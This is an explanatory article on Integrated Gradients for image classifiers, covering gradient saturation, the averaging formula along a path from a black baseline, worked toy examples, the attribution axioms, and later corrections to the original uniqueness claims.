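# Integrated Gradients for image classifiers: averaging gradients along a straight line to a zero image, and how many samples the average needs

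## Gradient maps of image classifiers and why they saturate

Integrated Gradients (IG) is a method for explaining the output of an image classifier, a program that scores a picture against a fixed list of labels. For one picture and one label, IG gives each pixel a number, called its attribution, that represents the pixel's share of the score. Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan of Google developed IG in 2016 and 2017 in response to the failure of a simpler method. That method uses the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes when each pixel changes slightly, and treats pixels with large gradients as important. But in trained networks the gradient is often close to zero at pixels the score depends on, a condition researchers call saturation. To address this, IG averages the gradient over a series of pictures between a black image and the original. Saturation has two separate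 causes, and whether averaging is a good remedy depends on the cause.

### From pixels to class scores

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with one value each for red, green and blue, is a list of 150,528 numbers. A classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one score per class. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021), in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification*, write it as a map from N × N pixel values to C class scores. For ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in the experiments below, C is 1,000, and some classes are as narrow as "reflex camera" and "fireboat".

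The classifiers in those experiments are convolutional neural networks, which compute the function in layers. A layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each, and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Pooling layers in between shrink the grid, often by keeping only the largest of several neighbouring values. Training sets the weights through many small corrections on labelled pictures. After training the weights stay fixed, and the network is a very long formula. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write this formula as weighted sums nested inside non-linear functions.

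The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A final step, the softmax, converts the logits z_1, …, z_n into positive scores that add up to 1:

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_n))

Logits of 5, 2 and 0, for example, become softmax scores of about 0.946, 0.047 and 0.006. The scores depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three logits leaves the scores unchanged. People often read softmax scores as probabilities. "Class score" can mean either the logit or the softmax score, and it matters which one is meant.

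### The gradient and the maps drawn from it

The gradient of a class score is the list of its derivatives with respect to the pixel values. If S is the score and x_i is the value of pixel i, then ∂S/∂x_i is the rate at which S changes as x_i alone changes. A derivative of 2 means that raising the pixel value by 0.001 raises the score by about 0.002.

Measuring 150,528 such rates by changing one value at a time would take more than 150,000 runs of the network. Backpropagation computes all of them in a single backward pass, using the chain rule, by which the derivative of a nested function is the product of the derivatives of its parts. The computer runs the network forwards and stores the intermediate values, then works back from the class score layer by layer, multiplying as it goes. A weighted sum multiplies the incoming derivative by its weights. A ReLU passes the derivative on where its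 input was positive and replaces it with zero elsewhere. A max-pooling layer sends it only to the position that held the largest value. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives these rules for each type of layer.

A toy network with a single pixel x computes the score 3 × ReLU(2x − 1). At x = 1, the ReLU's input is 1, so its derivative is 1 and the backward pass gives a gradient of 3 × 1 × 2 = 6. When the input is negative, the ReLU's derivative is 0 and it passes no gradient back to earlier layers. At x = 0.2, the input is −0.6, so the gradient is 3 × 0 × 2 = 0.

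Training uses the same procedure to work out how to adjust the weights. It doesn't need derivatives with respect to the pixels, because the training images stay fixed, and Ayyar and colleagues point out that the backward pass normally stops before it reaches the input. To explain an output, the pass has to continue to the pixels.

Wang and colleagues define an attribution method as one that takes a classifier and an input and returns an importance score for each input feature. These scores, arranged in the shape of the image, form an attribution map, which many authors call a saliency map and software usually displays as a heatmap. A colour image has three scores at each position, and authors combine them in different ways. Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value, while Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, add the absolute values. Both methods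 discard the sign, so the map no longer shows whether a pixel raises or lowers the class score.

The simplest map is the plain gradient at the input image, also called the *vanilla gradient*. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) defines it as the gradient of the predicted class's logit. A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each derivative by the value of its pixel.

The reason for both comes from linear models. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, the gradient would equal the weights for every picture, and weight times pixel value would be exactly what each pixel adds to the score. These products would sum to the score minus the constant. Sundararajan and his co-authors started from this practice in *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (2017), on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, and asked how far it carries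 over to deep networks. A deep network is not linear, but near any given picture it is close to its tangent, the linear function with the same value and slope at that picture. Gradient times input is then an estimate of how much the score would fall if the pixel went to zero, as Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) note in *Not Just A Black Box*. The estimate extrapolates the slope at the picture all the way to zero, so it can be badly off if the slope changes on the way.

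Gradients were used to explain classifiers before they were applied to deep image networks. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2010) defined an "explanation vector" as the gradient of the class probability at a data point. The sign of each entry shows whether raising that feature raises or lowers the probability, and its size shows how strongly. The paper applied the method to iris flowers, handwritten digits and a drug-discovery problem, predicting whether a compound causes mutations.

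In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied gradient maps to photographs, using a convolutional network they had trained on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures. They read the gradient as showing which pixels need the least change to affect the score most, and expected those pixels to lie on the object. To check, they combined the maps with colour segmentation and entered the result in that year's ImageNet localisation challenge, where systems must draw a box around the object. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. The winning system had trained with object positions and theirs only with image labels, so the plain gradient must carry a fair amount of information about where an object is. It still fails on particular images and pixels, and those failures need a more specific explanation than that the maps are worthless.

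### What saturation means

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan reduce the problem to one input in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Their function is

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

At x = 0 the ReLU's input and output are both 1, so f is 0. As x grows from 0 to 1, the ReLU's output falls to 0 and f rises to 1, with a gradient of 1. Beyond x = 1 the ReLU's output stays at 0, so f stays at 1 and its gradient is 0. At x = 2, the gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input are therefore both 0, even though x is the function's only input and accounts for the whole rise in f.

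The gradient at x = 2 is correctly zero, because a slight change in x there leaves f unchanged. But someone who asks for an attribution wants to know how the output came to be 1 instead of 0, and the gradient there doesn't help explain that.

Deleting the input would give the right answer here, since f drops back to 0. With several inputs, deletion can fail too. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which presents a competing method called DeepLIFT, describes a network whose output is the sum of its two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 changes nothing, because the other keeps the output at 1. The gradient is also zero for both inputs. Photographs are full of this redundancy. A camera, for example, has a lens, a body and a brand name, and a classifier may need only one of them.

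Flat stretches can also come from an inactive ReLU. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network whose output falls from 0.5 to 0.1 when its two inputs go from 0 to −1. The output falls because a ReLU in the middle of the network switches off, but once it is off, the gradient for both inputs is zero and doesn't reflect the unit's effect. Older non-linear functions such as the sigmoid and tanh have a milder version of this problem, since they level off at both ends without becoming exactly flat.

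Baehrens and colleagues had already considered what to do when the derivative is zero. In their example, three clusters lie in a row, and the middle one belongs to a different class from its neighbours. The probability of that class peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so the explanation vector there is zero, even though only horizontal position separates the classes. Second derivatives help in this example because they show along which axis the probability falls away from the peak, though not whether left or right matters more. Where the probability is flat over a whole region, second derivatives are also zero, and Baehrens and colleagues conceded that their approach then gives no meaningful explanation. They suggested smoothing the classifier more heavily, so that the boundary still affects the derivative at points in the interior of a class, and left methods that look beyond the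 neighbourhood of the point to future work.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, also treat saturation as a property of the region where one takes the gradient, which is close to zero there and so gives the user little information. They distinguish saturation from gradient shattering, in which derivatives fluctuate wildly between neighbouring inputs and may be large. The two problems need different fixes, and a map can have both.

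### Flattening by the softmax

The first cause of saturation lies in the last step of the network. Write p for the softmax score of the target class c and z_c for its logit, and differentiate the softmax formula by the quotient rule. The numerator and one term of the denominator depend on z_c, which gives

∂p/∂z_c = p − p² = p(1 − p).

For any other class i, the numerator does not depend on z_i, so ∂p/∂z_i = −p·p_i. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) derives both cases in one formula.

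The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. It falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, and it goes to zero as the score p approaches 1. So a classifier that is right and confident has a small softmax gradient even if its logits still change with the pixels. The factor is also small when p is near 0, so taking the gradient at a black image, which gets almost no score for the class, has the same problem.

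To get from the logits to the pixels one applies the chain rule over all classes. The other classes' scores add up to 1 − p, so the same factor comes out in front of the whole expression:

∂p/∂x_i = p(1 − p) × (∂z_c/∂x_i − the average of the other logits' derivatives),

where the average gives each rival class a weight in proportion to its softmax score. Two things follow for the map. The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every pixel, so it shrinks the map without changing its pattern, and a display that rescales brightness hides the shrinkage altogether. What does change the pattern is the subtraction. A pixel that raises the target logit and its strongest rival by equal amounts gets credit in the logit's map and hardly any in the softmax map. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) contains a proof of the same relation for Grad-CAM, a method that builds coarse maps from gradients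 at a late layer: the softmax map is a sum of differences between the target's map and those of the other classes, weighted by their probabilities.

Using logits removes the factor, and Shrikumar and colleagues recommended them for that reason. Simonyan and colleagues had used logits to generate pictures that maximise a class's score, because a softmax score can also rise when the logits of competing classes fall, which doesn't help show the class itself. Lerma and Lucas point out a drawback of logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax scores unchanged, so two networks can give identical softmax scores for all pictures near a given one and still have very different logit gradients. A pixel that raises all 1,000 logits equally has no influence on the classification, yet it may have the largest logit gradient. They recommend logits for methods that vanishing gradients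 would severely impair, and softmax scores for methods such as IG that collect gradients at many points.

Recent papers do not all follow that advice. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, define the class score as the logit, while the Google authors used softmax scores throughout. The two scores give different maps, so the first item on Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist is to state which score is being explained.

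### Flattening inside the network

Saturation can occur without a softmax, as it does in the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), so switching to logits may not remove it. In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues measured whether the logits of real classifiers also saturate.

Their network was GoogLeNet, a 22-layer classifier from 2014, which they call by its codename, Inception. They chose thirty ImageNet photographs at random and dimmed each one by multiplying all its pixel values by a number α between 0 and 1, so that α = 1 gives the original and α = 0 gives a black image. At each step they recorded the softmax score of the original's top class. The score levels off as α increases for all thirty photographs. For most of them it does so at about α = 0.2, so a picture at a fifth of its brightness scores nearly as high as the original. The plain gradient is computed at α = 1, where the score has already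 flattened.

Some of the thirty pictures had final scores well below 1, and their curves flattened too. The softmax factor cannot explain this, because at a score of 0.6, p(1 − p) is 0.24, close to its maximum. Sundararajan and colleagues then plotted the logits, which also level off. Next they compared the inner layers' activations (the numbers that a layer passes on) for the dimmed picture with those for the original. In every layer they plotted, the distance between the two stops changing much as α increases. In the deepest Inception layer, which has 50,176 units, the cosine distance (a measure of the angle between two lists of numbers) is below 0.01 for every α above 0.6, so the layer's pattern of activity is almost the same for both pictures. The researchers had not expected flattening so far from the output.

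One example on the blog lets us roughly separate the two causes. GoogLeNet gives a photograph of a fireboat a softmax score of 0.999961. Gradient times input, summed over all pixels, is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, so the tangent at the photograph accounts for almost none of the score. The softmax factor at this score is about 3.9 × 10⁻⁵. Dividing by it gives about 1.2, the corresponding sum for the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which the softmax does not compress. The log-odds are just over 10 for the fireboat and negative for a black image, whose fireboat score is near zero. So the softmax makes the gradient some 25,000 times smaller, but even without it the tangent would account for less than an eighth of the rise in log-odds. The first cause is by far the larger here, but the second remains when logits are used instead of softmax scores.

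A dimming curve can be flat at α = 1 even when the gradients at individual pixels are large, a limitation the 2016 paper does not dwell on. The slope there equals the sum of gradient times input over all pixels, and that sum can be small because large positive and negative terms cancel. For one photograph, of a reflex camera, Sundararajan and colleagues also plotted the average absolute value of the gradient, which rules out cancellation. It is much larger at low α and nearly zero at high α. The individual derivatives therefore shrink too, at least for this image, though the plot is for the softmax score and so includes the factor p(1 − p).

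A photograph dimmed to a fifth of its brightness still contains the same shapes. Sundararajan and colleagues remark that one would expect a network to be robust to changes in intensity, since the training set presumably includes some dark pictures. Part of the flat stretch may therefore reflect a learned tolerance of poor lighting, rather than evidence being used up piece by piece as in the toy function. The gradient at the full picture is small under either explanation. But if the cause is tolerance of poor lighting, it is unclear whether the steep part of the curve, where the picture is very dark, has much to do with how the network handles the picture at normal brightness.

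Networks that take other kinds of input also saturate. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target protein, the score was flat for a short stretch, from α = 0.9 to 1. In a language model, the score of the next word also levelled off as the preceding words approached full strength. The extent of saturation evidently varies a great deal between networks, and the figure of 0.2 applies to GoogLeNet. Later researchers studied the flat stretch in image classifiers as a source of noise in IG maps.

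### The reflex camera and the learning hypothesis

The few derivatives that remain sizable may belong to the wrong pixels, which is a more serious problem than a uniformly faint map, since that could be brightened. The paper's main example is a photograph of a reflex camera, which GoogLeNet labels correctly with a score of 0.9938. In the plain gradient map, most of the bright pixels lie to the left of the camera and above it, and few lie on the camera itself.

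Sundararajan and colleagues considered two explanations for why the gradient map highlighted pixels beside the camera. Those pixels might matter to the network in a way that people do not anticipate, or the gradient might be a poor measure of importance. To test this, they blacked out the regions to the left of the camera and above it and ran the network again. The label stayed the same and the score rose slightly, to 0.9966. When they computed the gradient for the altered picture, most of the bright pixels again lay outside the camera. They concluded that the highlighted regions were irrelevant to the classification and that the gradient was a poor measure of importance.

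This test clearly shows that the network does not need those regions to recognise the camera. It does not show that the derivatives were wrong, since a small change to a background pixel may well move a score of 0.9938 very slightly in either direction, even though removing the whole background does not lower it. At that score the softmax factor is about 0.006, so the map ranks very small effects. The test also covers only one photograph. The paper reports that the gradient often missed the relevant pixels in other pictures, judging by eye, and it also compares gradient maps with IG maps on larger sets of images.

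The gradient maps for dimmed versions of the camera picture show the missing information. At low α, the brightest pixels in the maps are on the camera, and as α grows, the area above it gains in relative importance. Similarly, the fireboat and its spout of water dominate the maps for dimmed pictures, and the emphasis moves to the surroundings towards full brightness. Sundararajan and colleagues speculate that the network works as if it first settles the label from strong, distinctive patterns and then makes small adjustments from weaker ones. If so, the plain gradient would show only the adjustments.

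GoogLeNet's gradients were saturated even though the network was accurate, which might seem surprising because earlier work by Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio had linked saturated gradients to poor training. The Google researchers hypothesized that the gradients of important features become flat only after the network has learned those features adequately, when the image lies far from the boundary between classes. The middle cluster of Baehrens and colleagues shows the same situation, with a zero gradient at the point where the classifier is most certain.

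The mathematics of training gives this some support. Lerma and Lucas show that with cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in classification, the derivative of the error with respect to the correct class's logit is p − 1. While p is small, this is close to −1, and training raises the logit strongly. As p approaches 1, the derivative approaches 0, and the picture has little further effect on the weights. This explains why training tends to move pictures into the region where the softmax is flat and then leave them there. It does not explain why the logits and inner layers would also level off. Sundararajan and colleagues measured only finished networks, so they did not observe the gradients flattening during training.

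The choice of remedy depends more on the shape of the score curve than on how the weights were learned. The score rises steeply somewhere between the black image and the photograph, and the gradients along that rise are large. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed capturing these gradients by averaging the gradient over the whole line between the two images. In their examples, the large gradients fall on the object.

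## Averaging the gradient along a straight line

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan define IG in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* for a class score F, an image x and a baseline x′. The baseline is a reference image that stands for the absence of signal, and in their image experiments it is black. The attribution of pixel i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

### Reading the formula

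The interpolated image x′ + α(x − x′) goes from the baseline x′ at path position α = 0 to the image x at α = 1. At α = 0.3, every pixel is 30% of the way from its baseline value to its image value. With a black baseline, the expression simplifies to αx, which gives the same dimmed photographs that revealed saturation in GoogLeNet.

Backpropagation computes the derivative ∂F/∂x_i at an interpolated image just as it does at the original. The derivative is taken with respect to the pixel of the interpolated image. An easy mistake in code is to differentiate with respect to the original pixel x_i instead. The chain rule then multiplies the derivative by α, which shrinks the contribution of the darker images.

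Because α runs over an interval of length 1, the integral is the equally weighted average of the derivative over all positions on the line. Software approximates this average with the mean over a finite number of positions.

The factor in front, x_i − x′_i, is the pixel's change from baseline to image. A derivative measures the change in score per unit of pixel value, so multiplying it by the pixel's change gives an amount of score. A pixel with the same value in the baseline and the image gets an attribution of zero.

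The average gradient is the same whether the path runs from the baseline to the image or from the image to the baseline. Replacing α by 1 − α produces the same interpolated images in reverse order, so their gradients don't change. Only the sign of the change flips, because a rise in the score from baseline to image becomes a fall when the path is reversed.

Without the factor in front, the average gradient measures how strongly the score responds to a pixel, on average along the line. The attribution also takes into account the pixel's value in the image. In a linear model, the average gradient equals the pixel's weight, while the attribution with a zero baseline equals the weight times the pixel's value. The two can therefore rank pixels in opposite orders.

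### A network with two pixels

Take the function

F(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂),

with image (1, 1) and black baseline (0, 0). F is 0 at the baseline. It rises with x₁ + 0.5x₂ until that sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1. At the image the sum is 1.5, so F is flat there. The plain gradient is (0, 0), and gradient times input is (0, 0) as well.

On the line, both pixels equal α, and their weighted sum is 1.5α. When α is below 2/3, the ReLU's input is positive and the gradient of F is (1, 0.5). Above 2/3, the gradient is (0, 0). The average over the line is therefore 2/3 × (1, 0.5) = (2/3, 1/3). Both pixels change by 1, so the attributions are also (2/3, 1/3). They add up to 1, the full rise in F, and the first pixel gets twice as much as the second because its weight is twice as large.

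For the image (0.5, 2), the weighted sum is again 1.5 and the kink again falls at α = 2/3, so the average gradient is still (2/3, 1/3). Multiplying it by the pixel changes, 0.5 and 2, gives attributions of (1/3, 2/3). An IG map therefore ranks the second pixel above the first, the reverse of their order in a map of average gradients.

### Why the attributions add up

That the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′) is a general property of IG, called completeness. To prove it, write g(α) for the score at position α on the line, so that g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). When α grows slightly, each pixel i moves by x_i − x′_i times that growth. The chain rule adds up the effects of all the pixels:

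g′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)).

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of g′ from 0 to 1 is g(1) − g(0). Integrating the right-hand side term by term turns each term into IG_i, and so

Σ_i IG_i = F(x) − F(x′).

For a black baseline, g is the dimming curve. For the fireboat photograph, gradient times input summed to almost 0, but the IG attributions must sum to almost 1.

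Completeness lets a user read attributions as shares of the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that, for one molecule that a network classified as active against a target, pairs of bonded atoms together contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs contributed −3%.

Completeness alone is a weak requirement because it gives only one equation for 150,528 unknowns. A rule that divided the change in score equally among all pixels would satisfy it for every picture. Attributions of 100 and −99 would also satisfy it for two pixels that together raise the score by 1.

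### Kinks

The proof uses the derivative of F, but a ReLU has no derivative where its input is zero. In the two-pixel network this happens only at α = 2/3, and a single point does not affect an average over a continuous range. A larger network built from weighted sums, ReLUs and max-pooling has many more of these points, called kinks. The line normally crosses them at a finite number of positions, with a constant gradient in between, so they do not affect the integral. They do matter when software samples the line at a few points.

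The original proposition required only that F be continuous and differentiable "almost everywhere", meaning outside a set of zero volume. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is not enough. Cantor's staircase is a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 but has slope zero almost everywhere, so integrating its slope gives 0 instead of 1. They replace continuity with Lipschitz continuity, meaning that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. This condition rules out functions like Cantor's staircase, and common deep networks satisfy it.

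They also require F to have a gradient at almost every point of the line itself. A line has zero volume in pixel space, so F can have a gradient almost everywhere in that space and still have none along the line. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has no partial derivatives anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so IG is undefined for that line.

Software returns numbers even in this case. *The structure of conservative gradient fields* (2021) describes how the outputs of automatic differentiation, the technique behind backpropagation, typically obey the chain rule along curves. According to *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields* (2026), this covers all semialgebraic functions, which include networks of weighted sums, ReLUs and max-pooling. The computed attributions therefore still sum to the change in the network's output, but how they are divided among the pixels can be arbitrary.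 For example, the maximum of x₁ and x₂ can be written as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂. With the usual convention that a ReLU has slope 0 at 0, backpropagation gives (0, 1) along the whole line, so all the credit goes to x₂. Swapping the two pixels in the formula gives the same function, but all the credit then goes to x₁.

Such ties can occur in perfectly uniform areas of a photograph, such as an overexposed sky. Neighbouring inputs to a max-pooling layer stay equal there at every brightness, so the software's tie-breaking rule determines which position receives the gradient. The effect on a map is probably small, a shift of a few pixels in areas without detail.

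Near a tie, IG is well defined but can change abruptly. For the maximum function and a black baseline, it attributes the whole output to x₂ at the image (1, 1.001) and to x₁ at (1.001, 1). Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, prove that this can happen in networks with ReLU or max functions, so no fixed bound limits how much the attributions change when the image changes slightly. They derive such a bound for the case where the gradient of F varies smoothly.

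Unless the line runs inside a kink, the value of IG does not depend on how sharp the kinks are. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) shows that if we replace each ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, and gradually sharpen the curve, the attributions converge to those of the ReLU network.

### The axioms

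In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan justify their method by listing properties that any attribution method should have. They didn't want to rely on experiments because every test they could think of left it unclear whether a bad result came from a poor attribution method, a badly behaved network, or the side effects of altering the image.

Sensitivity(a) requires that if the image and baseline differ in one pixel and have different scores, that pixel gets a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient fails this requirement because of saturation. For example, the toy function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has zero gradient at x = 2, but IG with baseline 0 gives the input an attribution of 2 × 1/2 = 1, the full change in the function's value. Sensitivity(b), known in game theory as the dummy axiom, requires zero attribution for any pixel on which F does not depend. IG satisfies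 it because the derivative with respect to such a pixel is zero everywhere.

Implementation invariance means that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs must get equal attributions, even if their layers compute those outputs differently. IG satisfies this because it uses only the gradient of F, which depends on the function and not on the layers. Linearity means that if a score is a weighted sum of two networks' outputs, a·f₁ + b·f₂, its attributions must be the same weighted sum of the attributions for f₁ and f₂. IG satisfies this because derivatives and integrals are linear.

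The symmetry axiom applies to two pixels if swapping their values in any picture leaves F unchanged. If the two pixels also have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline, they must get equal attributions.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan remark that completeness implies sensitivity(a). Lundstrom and colleagues qualify this claim, noting that it holds for IG because IG assigns zero to unchanged pixels, so when only one pixel changes, that pixel must receive the whole difference in output. A method that can assign nonzero values to unchanged pixels could satisfy completeness by attributing the difference to them instead.

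The plain gradient also satisfies sensitivity(b), implementation invariance, linearity and symmetry, so the reasons to prefer IG over it are sensitivity(a) and completeness. The other axioms rule out other ways of fixing the gradient. The axioms constrain how an attribution method treats all possible functions. In a trained classifier, hardly any two pixels are exactly interchangeable and almost every pixel affects the output for some image, so symmetry and sensitivity(b) seldom directly constrain an actual attribution map.

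Economists had the same formula decades earlier. In a cost-sharing problem, F(x) is the cost of meeting the demands x₁, …, x_n of several participants, and the task is to divide that cost among them. A solution that originates in Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's 1974 book *Values of Non-Atomic Games* charges each participant an average marginal cost for every unit demanded. The average is taken as production grows from zero to full demand, with the proportions between the demands held fixed. If the participants are pixels and the cost is the class score, this solution is IG with a zero baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi discuss the correspondence in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019).

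### Straight lines, edges and the minimum function

Nothing in the proof of completeness needs the line to be straight. For any smooth path γ(t) from baseline to image, the quantity

∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (γ(t)) × γ_i′(t) dt

defines an attribution for pixel i, and the sum over all pixels is again F(x) − F(x′). Implementation invariance, linearity and sensitivity(b) carry over too. Methods of this form are known as path methods, and each path divides the same total differently.

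The main alternative to the straight line is a set of paths that change the pixels from baseline value to image value one at a time, each path in a different order. Each pixel's credit along a path is the change in F when that pixel changes. Averaging over all n! orders gives the Shapley-Shubik method, also known as Baseline Shapley. With two pixels there are only two orders. The table gives the attributions (first pixel, second pixel), which sum to 1, for three functions with baseline (0, 0).

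| Path | 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂) at (1, 1) | min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (IG) | (2/3, 1/3) | (1, 0) | (1/4, 3/4) |
| x₁ first, then x₂ | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Mean of both orders (Shapley-Shubik) | (3/4, 1/4) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses the minimum function, min(x₁, x₂), as an example. On the straight line, the image at position α is (α, 3α), so x₁ is always the smaller value. The gradient is therefore (1, 0) throughout, and IG gives all the credit to x₁. The edge paths switch on one pixel at a time. The minimum stays at 0 until the second pixel is switched on, so that pixel gets all the credit. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each pixel half.

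Both answers have a rationale. If the two inputs grow in proportion, x₁ limits the output at every point, so increasing x₂ alone would never raise it. But the output would be 0 if either input were 0, so the two are equally indispensable. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan call the preference for one answer "somewhat subjective".

The two methods differ more on the product x₁¹⁰⁰ × x₂. At the point (2, 2), Shapley-Shubik again gives each input half of the total, while IG gives x₁ 100/101 of it, in proportion to the number of times each input enters the product. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the equal split naive and the proportional one equitable.

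IG and Shapley-Shubik share most of their axioms. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) lists the dummy axiom, linearity, symmetry and invariance to changes of units for both. Only IG satisfies proportionality, which requires attributions to be in proportion to the input values when F depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. The last column of the table illustrates this. Shapley-Shubik satisfies demand monotonicity, which IG does not. This axiom requires that if F never falls when x_i rises, then raising x_i must not lower its attribution. For min(x₁, x₂) with x₂ fixed at 3, IG gives x₁ an attribution of 2 when x₁ = 2 but 0 when x₁ = 4, because x₂ is then the smaller input. Under Shapley-Shubik, the attribution rises from 1 to 1.5.

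*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) calls proportionality desirable for pictures. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn are less sure, and admit the axiom looks more natural for dividing money than for explaining a network. Brightness values from different places in a photograph are not obviously interchangeable the way dollars in a common fund are.

The practical argument for the straight line is stronger. The pixels of a 100 by 100 picture can be changed in 10,000! possible orders, and even a single order needs 10,000 runs of the network, while IG needs about 20 to 300 gradient computations. The edge paths also pass through images in which some pixels come from the baseline and the rest from the picture. These images may be unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan suspected that they would produce artefacts.

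### The uniqueness claims and their corrections

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* also argued that IG is the only reasonable choice, based on two claims that turned out to be false as stated. The first, Proposition 2, is that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity(b), linearity and completeness. The second, Theorem 1, is that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

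The proposition came from a theorem on cost sharing that Eric Friedman published in 2004. Lundstrom and colleagues checked its assumptions. In Friedman's setting, a larger demand never lowers the total cost, and nobody's share is negative. But a class score can fall as a pixel brightens, and attributions can be negative. Without Friedman's two restrictions, paths that double back also satisfy the four axioms, but his theorem covers only monotone paths, on which no input reverses direction.

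Such paths can give absurd results. For example, F = x₁ × x₂ never falls when either input rises within the unit square. A path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) can go right, up, left and down around the square, then right and up again. On this path, x₁ contributes 0 each time it rises, at x₂ = 0, and −1 when it falls, at x₂ = 1, so its attribution is −1. The attribution for x₂ is 2. The two add up to 1, and all four axioms hold.

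Lundstrom and colleagues repair the proposition by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It says that if F never falls as inputs move from their baseline values towards their image values, then no attribution may be negative. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and sensitivity(b) are exactly the monotone path methods and averages of them. Lundstrom and colleagues leave open whether the four original axioms alone would restrict attribution methods to averages of path methods, monotone or not. The repaired result rules out many methods but allows both IG and Shapley-Shubik, since both are averages of monotone path methods.

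Theorem 1 is flawed because the symmetry axiom constrains the path only for pairs of pixels with equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline. Lerma and Lucas prove that such pixels must have equal values all along the path, but that the path can curve for all other pairs. For an example of the constraint, take F = x₁ × x₂ and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The attribution of x₁ is the area under the path, and that of x₂ is the area above it. The two inputs play identical roles, so symmetry requires equal attributions. The straight line gives 1/2 to each, but the curve x₂ = x₁² gives 1/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂.

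In an appendix to the preprint of their paper, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) give an explicit curve of this kind. At time t, a pixel that changes by d in total has completed the fraction t^(d²) of its change. Against a black baseline, a pixel of value 1 has completed one sixteenth of its change at t = 1/16, while a pixel of value 0.5 has completed half. Pixels of equal value stay equal along the curve, so the method preserves symmetry. Lerma and Lucas call their own counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines because of it. However, some curved paths that preserve symmetry have a practical purpose, such as the adaptive path of *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021).

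Symmetry and affine scale invariance together single out the straight line. Affine scale invariance means, for example, that attributions should not change if we convert a temperature input from Fahrenheit to Celsius and adjust the network to compute the same output. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that IG is the only monotone path method that satisfies both axioms. We can see why by rescaling every pixel so that its baseline value becomes 0 and its image value becomes 1. All pixels now start equal and end equal, so symmetry applies to every pair, and they must all rise together along the diagonal. Undoing the rescaling turns the diagonal into the straight line from baseline to image.

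This may be less convincing for photographs. Temperatures and prices come in arbitrary units, but the pixels of a picture all share one scale, and nobody rescales one pixel alone. Whole colour channels, however, are routinely rescaled before a picture enters a network. The axiom guarantees that this leaves the attributions unchanged, as long as the baseline is rescaled in the same way.

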